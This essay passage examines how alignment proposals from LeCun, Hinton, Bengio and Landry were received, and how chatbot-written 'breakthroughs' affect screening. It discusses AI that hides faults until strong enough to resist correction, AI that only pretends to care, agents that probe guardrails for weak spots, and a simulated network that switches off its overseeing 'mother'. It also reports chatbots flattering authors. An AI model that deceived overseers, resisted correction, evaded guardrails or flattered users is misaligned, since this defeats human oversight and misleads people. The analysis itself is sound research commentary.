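Leventov also suggested adding components to the critic to check whether plans show sound ethics, science and reasoning. He admitted that this would take an enormous amount of new science and that people disagree about ethics. Byrnes said that even if only one person's opinions mattered, he would still have no idea what code to write, "not even vaguely". Leventov thought that working on the design would mainly be good practice for alignment researchers, who may one day have to find the flaws in proposals written by AI. He did not present his modification as a guarantee of safety.

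### Safety as an engineering problem

Ivan Vendrov, who summarised LeCun's paper on LessWrong, read it more sympathetically. He thought that if this architecture became dominant, safety work would resemble work on self-driving cars. Engineers can test each component separately, but the components interact with one another and with a varied world, so the whole system needs massive and continuing investment in testing and backup systems. Vendrov also expected such a machine to be easier to understand than many alternatives, because each planned action would have a clear reason, namely that the machine predicted a low cost.

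This fits LeCun's argument on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, and that reliability comes from continuous refinement. On this view, he did not need to specify the right intrinsic cost in 2022, any more than the first designers of jet engines needed a modern safety manual.

Vendrov said in his summary that he did not think anyone could predict in advance whether the machine's intelligent behaviour would be safe, and that he expected the outcome to depend mostly on the safeguards people put around it. Byrnes replied that what the machine is trying to do matters far more.

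A jet engine doesn't deliberately hide its faults, so when one fails on a test stand, engineers can learn from the failure and build another. Refining AI this way also works as long as failures are visible and people survive them, but it works badly if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Whether to accept Vendrov's reading or Byrnes's objection therefore depends on how much warning people will get, and LeCun's architecture doesn't settle that.

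Byrnes thought the comparison with ordinary engineering was also wrong about the order of work. He imagined someone proposing to bioengineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people. In his view, everyone should stop other work on the project until they had settled that question, because otherwise they might learn how to build the species before they knew how to make it care.

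### The exchange with Yudkowsky

LeCun had argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter that spring, calling it irresponsible to talk about AI as an existential threat and accusing Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a lead employee at Facebook, had contributed to "a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". LeCun argued that people already use law to manage corporations, which are more capable than any individual. Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance.

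LeCun also brought up credentials in another post from around that time, writing that scientists learn to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD and getting their research past an adviser and peer reviewers. Yudkowsky had done none of these things as a student, so the remark gave readers a reason to discount his arguments without examining them. Yudkowsky's remark about Facebook was also about the person making the argument, though it did answer a charge about harm to teenagers.

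The blogger who posted a transcript on LessWrong called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of bad faith. He added that he wouldn't have written the post if LeCun had not been Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun's job drew attention to his views, but it also led readers to judge him more harshly than they would have judged a stranger, because they thought he ought to know better and had the power to act on his mistakes. Several commenters suspected that his salary was influencing his opinions. One called him a troll, and another guessed that he was making little effort because he considered himself superior to his opponents.

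One commenter asked for more charity toward LeCun. The commenter conceded that his arguments were cursory and would seem strange to people steeped in alignment theory, then wrote, "But he's a Turing Award winner, for God's sake." The commenter added that LeCun had co-invented deep learning and had a rough plan for safety, and cited Vendrov.

The prize is a decent reason to assume that LeCun understands neural networks, and to look for a sensible idea behind a careless tweet. It is very little evidence that a frozen cost function can make a machine kind, since nobody had built one that did. The reference to Vendrov was more useful because it gave readers a version of LeCun's position that they could evaluate without considering the prize.

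Another commenter improved the discussion without mentioning LeCun's rank, by pointing out that the tweet the blogger had linked didn't say LeCun saw "zero threat" from AI, as the blogger had claimed. The blogger changed the line. Others then cited a statement in which LeCun said that, at worst, people wouldn't find a way to make such systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. The commenter agreed that this suggested far too low an estimate of the risk, but said it wasn't the same as saying there was no threat. LeCun seemed to be predicting that people would see the danger and stop, so the useful disagreement was about how early the warning would come and whether companies like Meta would act on it.

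LeCun got a friendlier reception elsewhere. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* describes him as the only one of deep learning's three "godfathers" not to acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. Its author didn't agree with everything he said but found him articulate and thoughtful. LeCun had the same prize in both settings, but the interview gave him more room to explain himself, and the author had set out to understand his position.

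Byrnes was also much more polite than the people arguing on Twitter. He called LeCun better qualified than most to work on the problem, invited him to join in, and allowed that his own guess about the design might be wrong. He also worked out steps that LeCun had left out, as Merton thought readers do for eminent authors. If a newcomer to LessWrong had proposed that AI should enjoy human company and dislike human pain, the proposal would have matched an entry on the moderator's list of common failures, as an idea that merely sounds helpful in English, and it would probably not have received several thousand words of careful criticism. But Byrnes had reasons to read LeCun closely apart from the Turing Award, since he worked on the same kind of architecture and LeCun was in a position to get it built.

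### Whether LeCun answered the objection

LeCun wrote on Twitter that he expected alignment to be "manageable & less difficult than many have claimed", but that the subject was "mere speculation" until somebody had a design for human-level AI. The second point somewhat weakens the criticism from Byrnes, who had to guess at the design before he could find fault with it. It weakens LeCun's own claim just as much, because if his architecture is too vague for anyone to show that it would be dangerous, he can't show that it would be controllable either.

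LeCun could have answered Byrnes with a checkable claim by writing down one intrinsic cost and explaining why a strong planner would not prefer something like the heroin plan, but he does not do so in any of these remarks. Byrnes had the impression that LeCun opposed all work on the problem, and had asked only that he say plainly if he did think it was worth doing.

LeCun discussed built-in safeguards again in 2025, when he commented on Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts. He has since left Meta and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. If the company builds planners of the kind he described in 2022, the most informative test would be to publish the cost function and let outsiders search for plans that score well but that people would hate. The company could then make the planner stronger and see whether such plans became easier to find. Showing that a robot follows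 its objective on familiar tasks would be much weaker evidence, because Byrnes never doubted that it would.

Byrnes was still working on the missing part in 2026. In December 2025 he called for a new field devoted to designing reward functions, which do the same job as LeCun's intrinsic cost. In July 2026 he published notes on how to give AI human-like social drives.

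## Geoffrey Hinton's maternal instincts and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and in 2025 each proposed a way for people to live safely alongside smarter-than-human AI. Hinton wants such AI to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Bengio wants a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but both men have about as much academic standing as anyone in AI. They differ much more in how much material they have given critics to assess.

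### A mother and her baby

Hinton described his idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reported for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton thought companies were wrong to aim for AI that submits to people, because much smarter systems would get around any restriction. He thought they might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He expected any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

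Hinton looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and said that the only model we have is "a mother being controlled by her baby". A mother could ignore her baby's crying, but instinct and social pressure make her respond. He argued that AI with a similar instinct would look after people even once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

He admitted that he didn't know how to build this, but said it was critical for researchers to work on it. He was much more confident about what would happen without it, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

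A superintelligent AI might be able to delete its maternal instinct. Hinton thought most such systems wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. An agent would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. For example, a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop loving the child.

Hinton has repeated the proposal many times without adding a method. In February 2026 he discussed it on the podcast episode *Why AI needs to be nicer to us and develop 'maternal instincts'*. That spring he told a Toronto conference that AI should care more about people than about itself, and that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he called this "the best I can do here, so far". He had called for a ban on developing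 superintelligence but expected somebody to build it anyway, so the maternal instinct is partly a fallback. He made the same case at a festival in Tenerife in October, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) noted that nobody had established a reliable way to give AI such instincts.

### What makes a mother care

According to an essay on illuminem that takes Hinton's metaphor seriously, maternal behaviour starts when the brain's reward circuits switch from aversion to attraction in response to infants. Those circuits evolved over a very long time, as animals that neglected their young left fewer descendants.

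The baby's cry therefore controls the mother only because evolution, not the baby, gave her a brain that makes her want to answer it. In Hinton's analogy people are the baby, but they would also have to do evolution's job of shaping the mother's brain, and the analogy includes no method for doing it. Engineers could try to imitate evolution by training many systems and keeping the ones that treat people well. But they would be selecting for behaviour, so a system that only pretended to care would also be kept.

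The essay suggests rewarding an AI for human wellbeing and penalising harm. That is a sensible place to start, but somebody still has to specify how the AI recognises wellbeing. Byrnes got stuck on the same problem when he tried to fill in LeCun's cost function.

Hinton's claim that there is only one example is also doubtful. One forum commenter suggested house cats, which get much smarter creatures to feed and shelter them, partly by exploiting human parental instincts. This partly supports Hinton, because it shows that care can extend to another species. LeCun made a similar observation about parental drives, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. But people also neuter their cats and keep them indoors, often believing that this is best for the cat.

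A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't overrule her about anything she considers important. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses how AI could spoil people by doing so much for them that they become passive. According to the paper, good caregiving develops people who can care about things themselves. Hinton expressed a similar hope on a slide in Toronto, that AI mothers would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Human mothers help a child do this by giving up control as the child grows up, but people would never catch up with a superintelligent mother.

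If Hinton is right that the instinct would last, mistakes in it would also be more dangerous. Suppose engineers build an AI that cares intensely about keeping people alive but very little about their freedom, so it might forbid mountaineering. If the engineers then tried to make it more permissive, it would have the same reason to refuse as a mother offered the pill, because more people would die under the new settings.

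### Whether a machine could care, and whether it should

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist and a longtime friend of Hinton's, responded at the same conference the next day. She told CNN that his was "the wrong way to frame it", and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if engineers knew how to build an AI mother. But she also called AI a tool, while Hinton was talking about agents that people can no longer control. If he is right about that, people would still need a way to preserve their agency.

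Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI and now runs an alignment company, preferred building collaborative relationships between humans and AI to instilling human values in it. Bengio and his co-authors had already given a reason to doubt that such relationships would be enough. They argued that deals between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that people may not have this protection against superintelligent agents.

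The philosopher Paul Thagard thought Hinton's proposal was implausible because computers lack the biochemistry behind the emotions that maternal care requires. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with his conclusion but denies that biochemistry is the whole problem. It suggests that attentive AI is easier to conceive of than maternal AI. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, concluded from Thagard's critique that a machine that simulates caring may stop when its incentives change.

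The point about incentives is stronger than the one about chemistry. Safety depends on whether the system reliably protects people, which it might do without feeling anything. Hormones help change what a mother's brain finds rewarding. Engineers can change a machine's rewards without hormones, but they don't know which change would produce lasting care.

Much of the press criticism was about motherhood. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, pointed out that many women don't bond with their babies immediately and that the bond often develops through experience. Boran called the metaphor sexist for treating care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and wanted governance and accountability instead. Hinton could answer the charge of sexism by saying "parental" instead of "maternal" without changing his argument much. The evidence about bonding is harder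 for him to answer, because an instinct that varies this much among people is a poor model for something that must not fail.

A mother of two made a related point on an alignment forum. In her experience, the instinct seemed more like a temporary phase, and she had seen it turn into control over grown children. One commenter replied that designers could leave out a mother's exhaustion and other interests and make care the AI's only goal. But the commenter saw a deeper problem in that mothers want things for their babies that the babies don't want, and deliberately shape what their children will come to value. An AI that copied this might change people's values to suit itself, believing this was good parenting.

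LeCun was much friendlier to Hinton's idea. In a LinkedIn post, he called it "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", meaning his own architecture with its hardwired drives. midian182 reported in *Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* that LeCun agreed with Hinton. Both men thought evolution gave parents useful drives, but they disagreed about whether people should stay in charge. LeCun considered empathy and submission to humans the two most important guardrails, while Hinton had proposed maternal instincts because he thought submission would fail.

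### Thirsty people and poisoned water

Asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes this exchange and then tries to implement the idea in a very small simulated world. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, so he has one neural network raise another.

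The people in this world get thirsty, and the child network has two time steps to bring each of them water. It gets 3 points of thanks for bringing clean water, but it can also earn points from a task of its own. Penalising it for neglecting someone doesn't guarantee that it will help, because a big enough reward from its own task will outweigh a penalty of any size. Suppose the penalty is 10 points. If its own task earns it 6 points, neglecting the person is worth −4, so it brings the water. If the task earns it 60, neglect is worth 50, and the person goes thirsty.

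Balogh uses a veto instead. A separate part of the network grades each action from 0 to 1 according to how much harm it would make unavoidable. If any actions score at least 0.5, the network must choose from those. Otherwise, it must choose one with the highest grade. It can consider its own reward only after applying these rules.

If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, giving it to someone scores 0. Continuing with the task scores 0.2, because too little time would then remain to replace the water and still help. Replacing the water scores 1, so the network has to do that, even if its own task is worth a million points.

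This worked well in Balogh's final experiments, where the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. An earlier version, which learned only from immediate harm, failed a test whose criteria Balogh had set in advance. He later decided that two of the criteria were badly designed, but one of the five runs still caused a lot of avoidable harm.

Balogh also calculated that, with his settings, the child does better by switching its mother off during training if the thanks for helping are worth less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task. This gives a precise meaning, in one tiny world, to Hinton's later remark that AI must care more about people than about itself.

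The guarantees depend on people supplying a correct list of harms and a correct model of what each action leads to, and on the veto and the network's update rule staying protected. Balogh says he has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep this mechanism, so Hinton's claim that a caring AI wouldn't want to remove its instinct remains untested. Balogh leaves language models for future work.

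The company Zenodelic.ai claimed much more in a press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026). It announced that its "Maternal Care Architecture" was ready for testing on Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The design gives an AI a map of its attachments, with human welfare and user safety at "power level 10". The release proposes a sensible comparison with an unmodified model but reports no results from it. Rating human welfare at 10 also does not settle how the system would recognise it.

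### Prediction without goals

Bengio, Cohen and eleven other co-authors published their proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, in February 2025, six months before Hinton's talk. They acknowledged the hope that future AI will be benevolent, as most people are, but thought it was unclear how to achieve this with current training methods. They also warned that natural empathy might tempt people to build AI in their own image. They therefore recommended building AI that is very good at understanding the world but doesn't try to change it.

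Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to stay uncertain when several theories fit the data.

In an invented example, an AI agent proposes releasing a new chemical into a river. One theory has an 80 percent chance of being right and gives a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm. Another has a 20 percent chance of being right and puts that chance at 30 percent. A system that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Weighting both theories by their probability gives about 6 percent (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3), so if people had set the limit at 1 percent, the Scientist AI would block the release.

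Bengio and colleagues want to use the system in this way as a guardrail for other AI agents. They also want it to help human scientists and to help researchers work out how to build superintelligent AI more safely.

A predictor could still influence the world through its answers. For example, an election forecast might change the result if people believed it. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. They would also keep its training objective independent of real-world events, so that it would gain nothing by making its predictions come true.

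Bengio and his co-authors call Scientist AI "trustworthy and safe by design" and argue, unusually, that it should become safer as more computing power makes it stronger. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. They contrast this with current systems, citing evidence that more computing power can make those more deceptive.

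This guarantee holds only in the limit, and a real guardrail has only finite computation. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made the same objection to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. A capable agent might also seek out the cases where the guardrail is wrong, as it might with the critic in LeCun's design. Researchers could test this by training an agent to get harmful plans past the guardrail, then checking whether giving the guardrail more computing power makes this harder.

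Small risks also add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that takes a million actions, each just under the limit and with independent risks, has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. A stricter limit would lower that chance, but it would also block many harmless actions whose effects the system is unsure about.

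People would also have to decide which harms to ask about. Bengio and colleagues think it seems impossible to define the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. But a useful guardrail could start with questions like "Will this action kill anyone?", which is much easier to answer than the question Hinton's AI mother would face, "What would be good for these people?"

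Perhaps the biggest difficulty is how easily someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and say that preventing it will take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails. They call the Scientist AI a building block, which is fair. In Carlsmith's terms, it would help people avoid the alignment problem only if nobody with access to it wanted an agent badly enough to build one.

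### Two receptions

CNN, Futurism and TechSpot covered Hinton's idea within days, as did Rogelberg (2025), in *tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, for Fortune. Journalists were still arguing about it more than a year later. His fame must have helped it get this attention, since a stranger with the same idea and no method would have had trouble getting onto the stage at Ai4. But he was also speaking at a press-friendly event and using a vivid metaphor about mothers, which many readers had an opinion about before reading past the headline.

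The attention did not lead to many technical replies, because Hinton hadn't proposed a method for anyone to examine. Balogh had to invent the veto, the grades and the list of harms, so Hinton's idea would not be weakened if Balogh's design turned out to be useless. On Arbital, the defender had worried about high-status "15-Second-Solvers", and Hinton resembles one in offering a single simple idea, though he was unusually frank about not knowing how to make it work. Bengio's paper describes a design that a critic could weaken by refuting its claim about computing power or finding a way past the guardrail. Academic standing doesn't explain this difference between the proposals, since both men have it.

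Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, and it started with about $30 million from donors. The funding doesn't show whether the design or his record persuaded them. Hinton had asked other people to take up his idea, so comparing the two men's funding would be a poor way to tell which proposal donors thought was better.

A closer comparison involves Hinton's view on AI consciousness rather than alignment. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that an internal chatbot was sentient, and Google later fired him. In 2026 Hinton said that AI was already conscious. An interviewer who spoke to both men reported in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that many more people agreed with Hinton than with Lemoine, or at least gave his view some credence, although most still disagreed. One person thought Hinton was very likely wrong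 but added that "he's Hinton because he's willing to make this bet".

That person was giving Hinton credit for his past successes, and others may have done the same. But chatbots had improved enormously in four years, which is a good reason to take the claim more seriously no matter who makes it. The interviewer was also giving his impression of the replies and did not report a count.

Hinton's standing didn't stop Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, from dismissing his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, Huang said that a number doesn't become scientific just because a scientist says it. Huang has an interest in the matter because he sells the chips that AI companies depend on, but he is right, and the same reasoning applies to proposals. Hinton says that making AI submit to people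 will fail, LeCun says that submission is essential, and Bengio would rather not build the agent at all. All three share the same Turing Award, so the award is no reason to believe one of them over the others.

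## Outsiders with sweeping claims: Forrest Landry's impossibility argument and work written with chatbots

Hinton offered an idea without a method, and journalists discussed it for more than a year. Most outsiders who make equally sweeping claims struggle to find even one careful reader. Forrest Landry, an independent philosopher, argues that no method, including alignment, can keep advanced AI safe in the long run. His main advocate among AI safety researchers is Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams, often of beginners, try out alignment research.

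### Why Landry thinks lasting safety is impossible

Landry's argument starts from what an AI's parts need to keep working, whereas most arguments about dangerous AI start from what the AI would want. Ellen's summaries of the argument concern AI that maintains and extends its own hardware and code. The parts of such a system vary over time, and some variants have side effects that help them last longer or spread. Those variants become more common even if no person or AI intended it. Machines can operate in a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies can survive, and Landry thinks they also need that range. So he expects selection to push the planet, over a long time, towards conditions that suit machines and kill people. His supporters call this substrate-needs convergence.

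An AI that cared about people would presumably try to stop this, but Ellen thinks it couldn't. It takes many pieces of code to monitor the effects of one piece, and the monitoring code has side effects of its own. Inspection also takes time, and a harmful effect may be out of reach before the inspection ends. Some effects start microscopic and grow, as small disturbances can in any chaotic system. Ellen thinks a more capable AI wouldn't do better, because the possible interactions between its parts and the world would grow faster than its ability to track them.

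One commenter replied that an intelligent AI with the right goals would notice this danger and choose to prevent it. The commenter argued that if the AI had no rivals, conditions on Earth would depend on its decisions rather than on selection, and that it could use error-correcting codes to protect its goals from corruption. Ellen answered that his post had argued against the ability the commenter was assuming, and that the commenter was attributing "a magical quality" to error correction.

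They were both partly right about error correction. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goals and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, two or more will go wrong together about three times in a million, and extra copies would make this even rarer. But if the goals leave out something people need, all three copies will leave it out, and the repairs will preserve the omission. Ellen similarly wrote that correcting errors at one layer of a system tells you little about how to detect them at a higher one.

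The idea that control requires tracking every side effect is much harder to defend. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking a single air molecule. Ellen could reply that the thermostat's designer knew what to measure, while a changing population of machines would keep producing new kinds of harm. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how often serious new harms would appear and how fast a very capable AI could catch them, and counting possible interactions can't settle either question.

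Whether disaster is certain "in the long run" also depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the chance of a fatal failure stays at 1 percent a year, disaster is nearly certain eventually, because small risks add up, as they would with Bengio's guardrail. If the AI instead halves the risk every year, starting from 1 percent, the total risk over all future time stays below 2 percent. Disaster therefore isn't inevitable just because some risk remains every year. Landry needs to show that no AI could reduce the risk fast enough.

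Even a sound version of the argument would not undermine all alignment research. Carlsmith's definition of a solution doesn't require permanent safety, so people could solve the problem in his sense and still face Landry's danger centuries later.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry also uses Rice's theorem, a computer science result from the 1950s. The theorem is that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Landry argues from this that nobody can reliably check whether an AI system will behave safely.

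A short example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P that has nothing to do with valves, we could write a new program that runs P to the end and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve only if P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

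But the theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print a zero will never open a valve. Engineers can also use a checker that may answer "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. They would reject some safe programs, but they wouldn't need to solve Turing's problem. So a limit on judging all programs need not apply to one designed to be verifiable.

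Landry's supporters could make a better reply by pointing to how people currently build AI. Engineers train neural networks without designing them to be verified, and whether a system is safe depends on the world as well as on the program's output. These are serious difficulties, but they don't follow from Rice's theorem. Ellen acknowledged that the answers Landry gave about the theorem in a podcast interview needed more explanation.

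### "Probably crankery"

Landry's work came up again in a discussion of whether AI Safety Camp deserved funding. One commenter called his writing "probably crankery" and put the probability at more than 90 percent. The commenter admitted to not understanding the passage Ellen had offered for inspection, but said it read vaguely like a summary of crankery. The commenter also found Landry's writing hard to read and saw little sense in spending time on it. Ellen had already linked to another critic, who thought the entire scientific community would probably take the same view, though he called that remark somewhat hyperbolic.

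Ellen objected that people were relying on surface impressions of an argument that takes a lot of background to follow. He asked whether a community should judge a formal argument by social proof, meaning what others think of it or its author. He also worried that insiders would create an echo chamber by judging outside work quickly and confidently.

In defence, the commenter said that people have to rely on either their own judgement or some kind of social proof, and that the commenter's own judgement might be biased, so they were trying not to lean on it. They trusted MATS, a competitive training programme for alignment researchers, partly because of its prestige, and admitted that this approach had flaws.

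The same commenter did assess one post from the camp directly, because it built on the commenter's own research. The commenter found it a little weaker than that research and estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks. A member of the team replied the same day that 12 to 15 was more likely. Nobody could correct the "90 percent" figure in this way, because it was a guess about writing that the commenter hadn't worked through.

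Ellen also used social proof. He mentioned that Anders Sandberg, a well-known researcher on the long-term future, had spent six hours discussing the argument. He also said that the podcast's host, Jim Rutt, understood complexity theory, since Rutt had chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. The time Sandberg spent is some evidence that the argument is worth discussing, but it doesn't show whether he accepted it.

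Ellen pointed out that important ideas have often come from unexpected places in forms that insiders found inscrutable, and gave Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem as an example. Gödel is an awkward example because he was a trained logician, experts could check his proof line by line, and von Neumann saw its importance almost at once. Outsiders can learn from his case that experts will consider a strange conclusion much sooner when the steps are easy to check.

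Ellen's best question was what a reader who is 95 percent sure that the reasoning is unsound should do about the remaining 5 percent. A 5 percent chance that nobody can ever make advanced AI safe would justify a lot of reading. He noted that Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists, and suggested spending a few million to investigate the opposite. But a reader who can't follow an argument has no good way to tell a 5 percent chance from a 0.05 percent chance, and many authors of obscure arguments could ask for the same treatment.

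One remedy that takes little effort is for a single trusted person to read the work closely and report back, as Dewey tried to do with MIRI's agenda. Another is for Ellen or Landry to isolate one short step that the whole argument depends on and invite people to refute it. Landry has asked critics to go through the reasoning step by step with him, which is fair, but a stranger would have to make a large commitment at the start.

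### Breakthroughs that a chatbot has already praised

Landry had at least one committed human reader, but since 2025 many people have come to believe they have made a scientific breakthrough because a chatbot told them so. The alignment researcher who posts as eggsyntax (2025) wrote a guide for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) These people have typically published no peer-reviewed work in the area and have had a long conversation with a chatbot that helped write the mathematics or code. Their work often uses words like "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". As a wild guess, eggsyntax thought chatbots might have increased the number of such people tenfold.

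The guide recommends three steps. The first is to show the work to a different chatbot with its memory turned off, without mentioning who wrote it, because chatbots tend to flatter authors. People should decide in advance how much weight to give the answer. The second is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish its predictions, and then run an experiment that could prove it false. The third, for authors who pass both checks, is to write the shortest and clearest version they can and ask politely for feedback. Telling scientists at length how important the work is makes them less likely to take it seriously.

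Commenters tried the first check. One submitted an essay deliberately written to sound like a crank's, claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the author's own. Another commenter had a chatbot produce about 200 kilobytes of what they called AI slop, then asked GPT-5 Pro to compare it with several admired essays, and it ranked the slop first. When the request was worded differently, the same text was classed as the work of a crank. Newer models may do better, but eggsyntax had already decided to drop Gemini from the recommendations.

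An unreliable check can still be useful to the author of a claimed breakthrough. Suppose 1 such claim in 1,000 is real, and a chatbot in a new conversation approves 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones. A claim that passes has only about a 0.9 percent chance of being real, which is nine times the original chance but still too low to give a busy physicist a reason to read it. A claim that fails has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being real, which gives its author a good reason to look for the mistake.

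Charlie Steiner, commenting on the guide, objected to its account of science because scientists also do observational studies, build equipment and find simpler explanations of known results, none of which has to begin with a hypothesis and an experiment. He worried that readers would feel the standards were meant to exclude them. But he agreed that the steps serve a social purpose, since they let an underdog convince scientists without asking them to do much work.

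Other commenters thought the guide neglected importance. A claim about the number of people in a classroom can be new, precise and true, yet of no interest to any scientist. One conference reviewer often finds results that are correct but uninteresting, and the review form usually has a box for this. Another commenter warned that communities can redefine importance in ways that exclude outsiders. eggsyntax left importance out because it is harder to assess objectively and because many rejected posts had more basic problems, such as adding quantities measured in different units.

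One reader remembered believing they had solved P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. They had found a clever way to turn hard problems into easy ones, but later realised that the easy problems weren't equivalent to the originals. The reader guessed that a crackpot is someone who gets this excited and tells everybody before looking for the flaw. People did this long before chatbots, but a chatbot can encourage them at any hour and write the paper for them.

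### When anyone can write like an insider

On Arbital, Yudkowsky wanted newcomers to show they knew the usual obstacles before expecting a reply. In 2016, a proposal that discussed utility indifference correctly was decent evidence that its author had read a lot. A chatbot can now add the right terms, a related work section and a list of limitations in about a minute.

The effect on screening can be large. The table uses the earlier example, in which 5 of 1,000 proposals are useful, and adds invented figures for vocabulary.

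| Sign | Useful proposals with the sign | Other proposals with the sign | Chance that a proposal with the sign is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right vocabulary, before chatbots | 60% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Right vocabulary, with chatbots | 90% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Recognised credentials | 60% | 9.7% | 3% |

In this example, vocabulary was a better guide than credentials before chatbots became common, and anyone willing to study could learn it. Now judging by vocabulary is barely better than choosing at random. Credentials are no more informative than they were, but readers who need a quick filter have more reason to use them, because a chatbot can't give its user a professorship or ten years of published work. This hurts serious outsiders, because their months of study are harder for readers to recognize.

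The people who run venues face the same pressure. LessWrong keeps a public page of rejected posts, and its reasons for rejection include writing that seems to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap" and work that a chatbot generated or heavily helped to write. In October 2025 arXiv, the main site where researchers in computer science and mathematics post papers before peer review, announced that its computer science section would stop taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. LeCun's 2022 paper on his architecture was a position paper, and so are many alignment proposals. Under the new rule, established researchers must approve such papers before they can appear on arXiv.

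Mathematicians have started to build alternatives to arXiv. A commenter on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog described one called Hexagon, which accepts work that authors can't or don't want to put on arXiv. Contributors must believe in good faith that their work is correct and interesting, and make an honest effort to cite earlier research. This gives outsiders somewhere to publish, but an author misled by a chatbot's praise can meet both conditions, so readers still have to judge which papers are sound.

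A ban on AI help would also exclude good work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. There is now much less reason to doubt, as one commenter on eggsyntax's guide and many others did in 2025, that people can use chatbots for novel research they couldn't have done alone.

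### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they covered 372 groups of results, and the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts resembled the submissions that forums reject, because a machine wrote most of the text, the claims were enormous, and experts found some of the writing unintelligible. But leading mathematicians were reading them within hours.

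Some of those readers said what they would have done if a stranger had sent them the work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if someone he didn't know had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that a senior colleague, after trying to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, said he would have thrown it straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. Both cases are hypothetical, but they describe a status effect quite exactly, in which readers treat the same text differently depending on who sent it.

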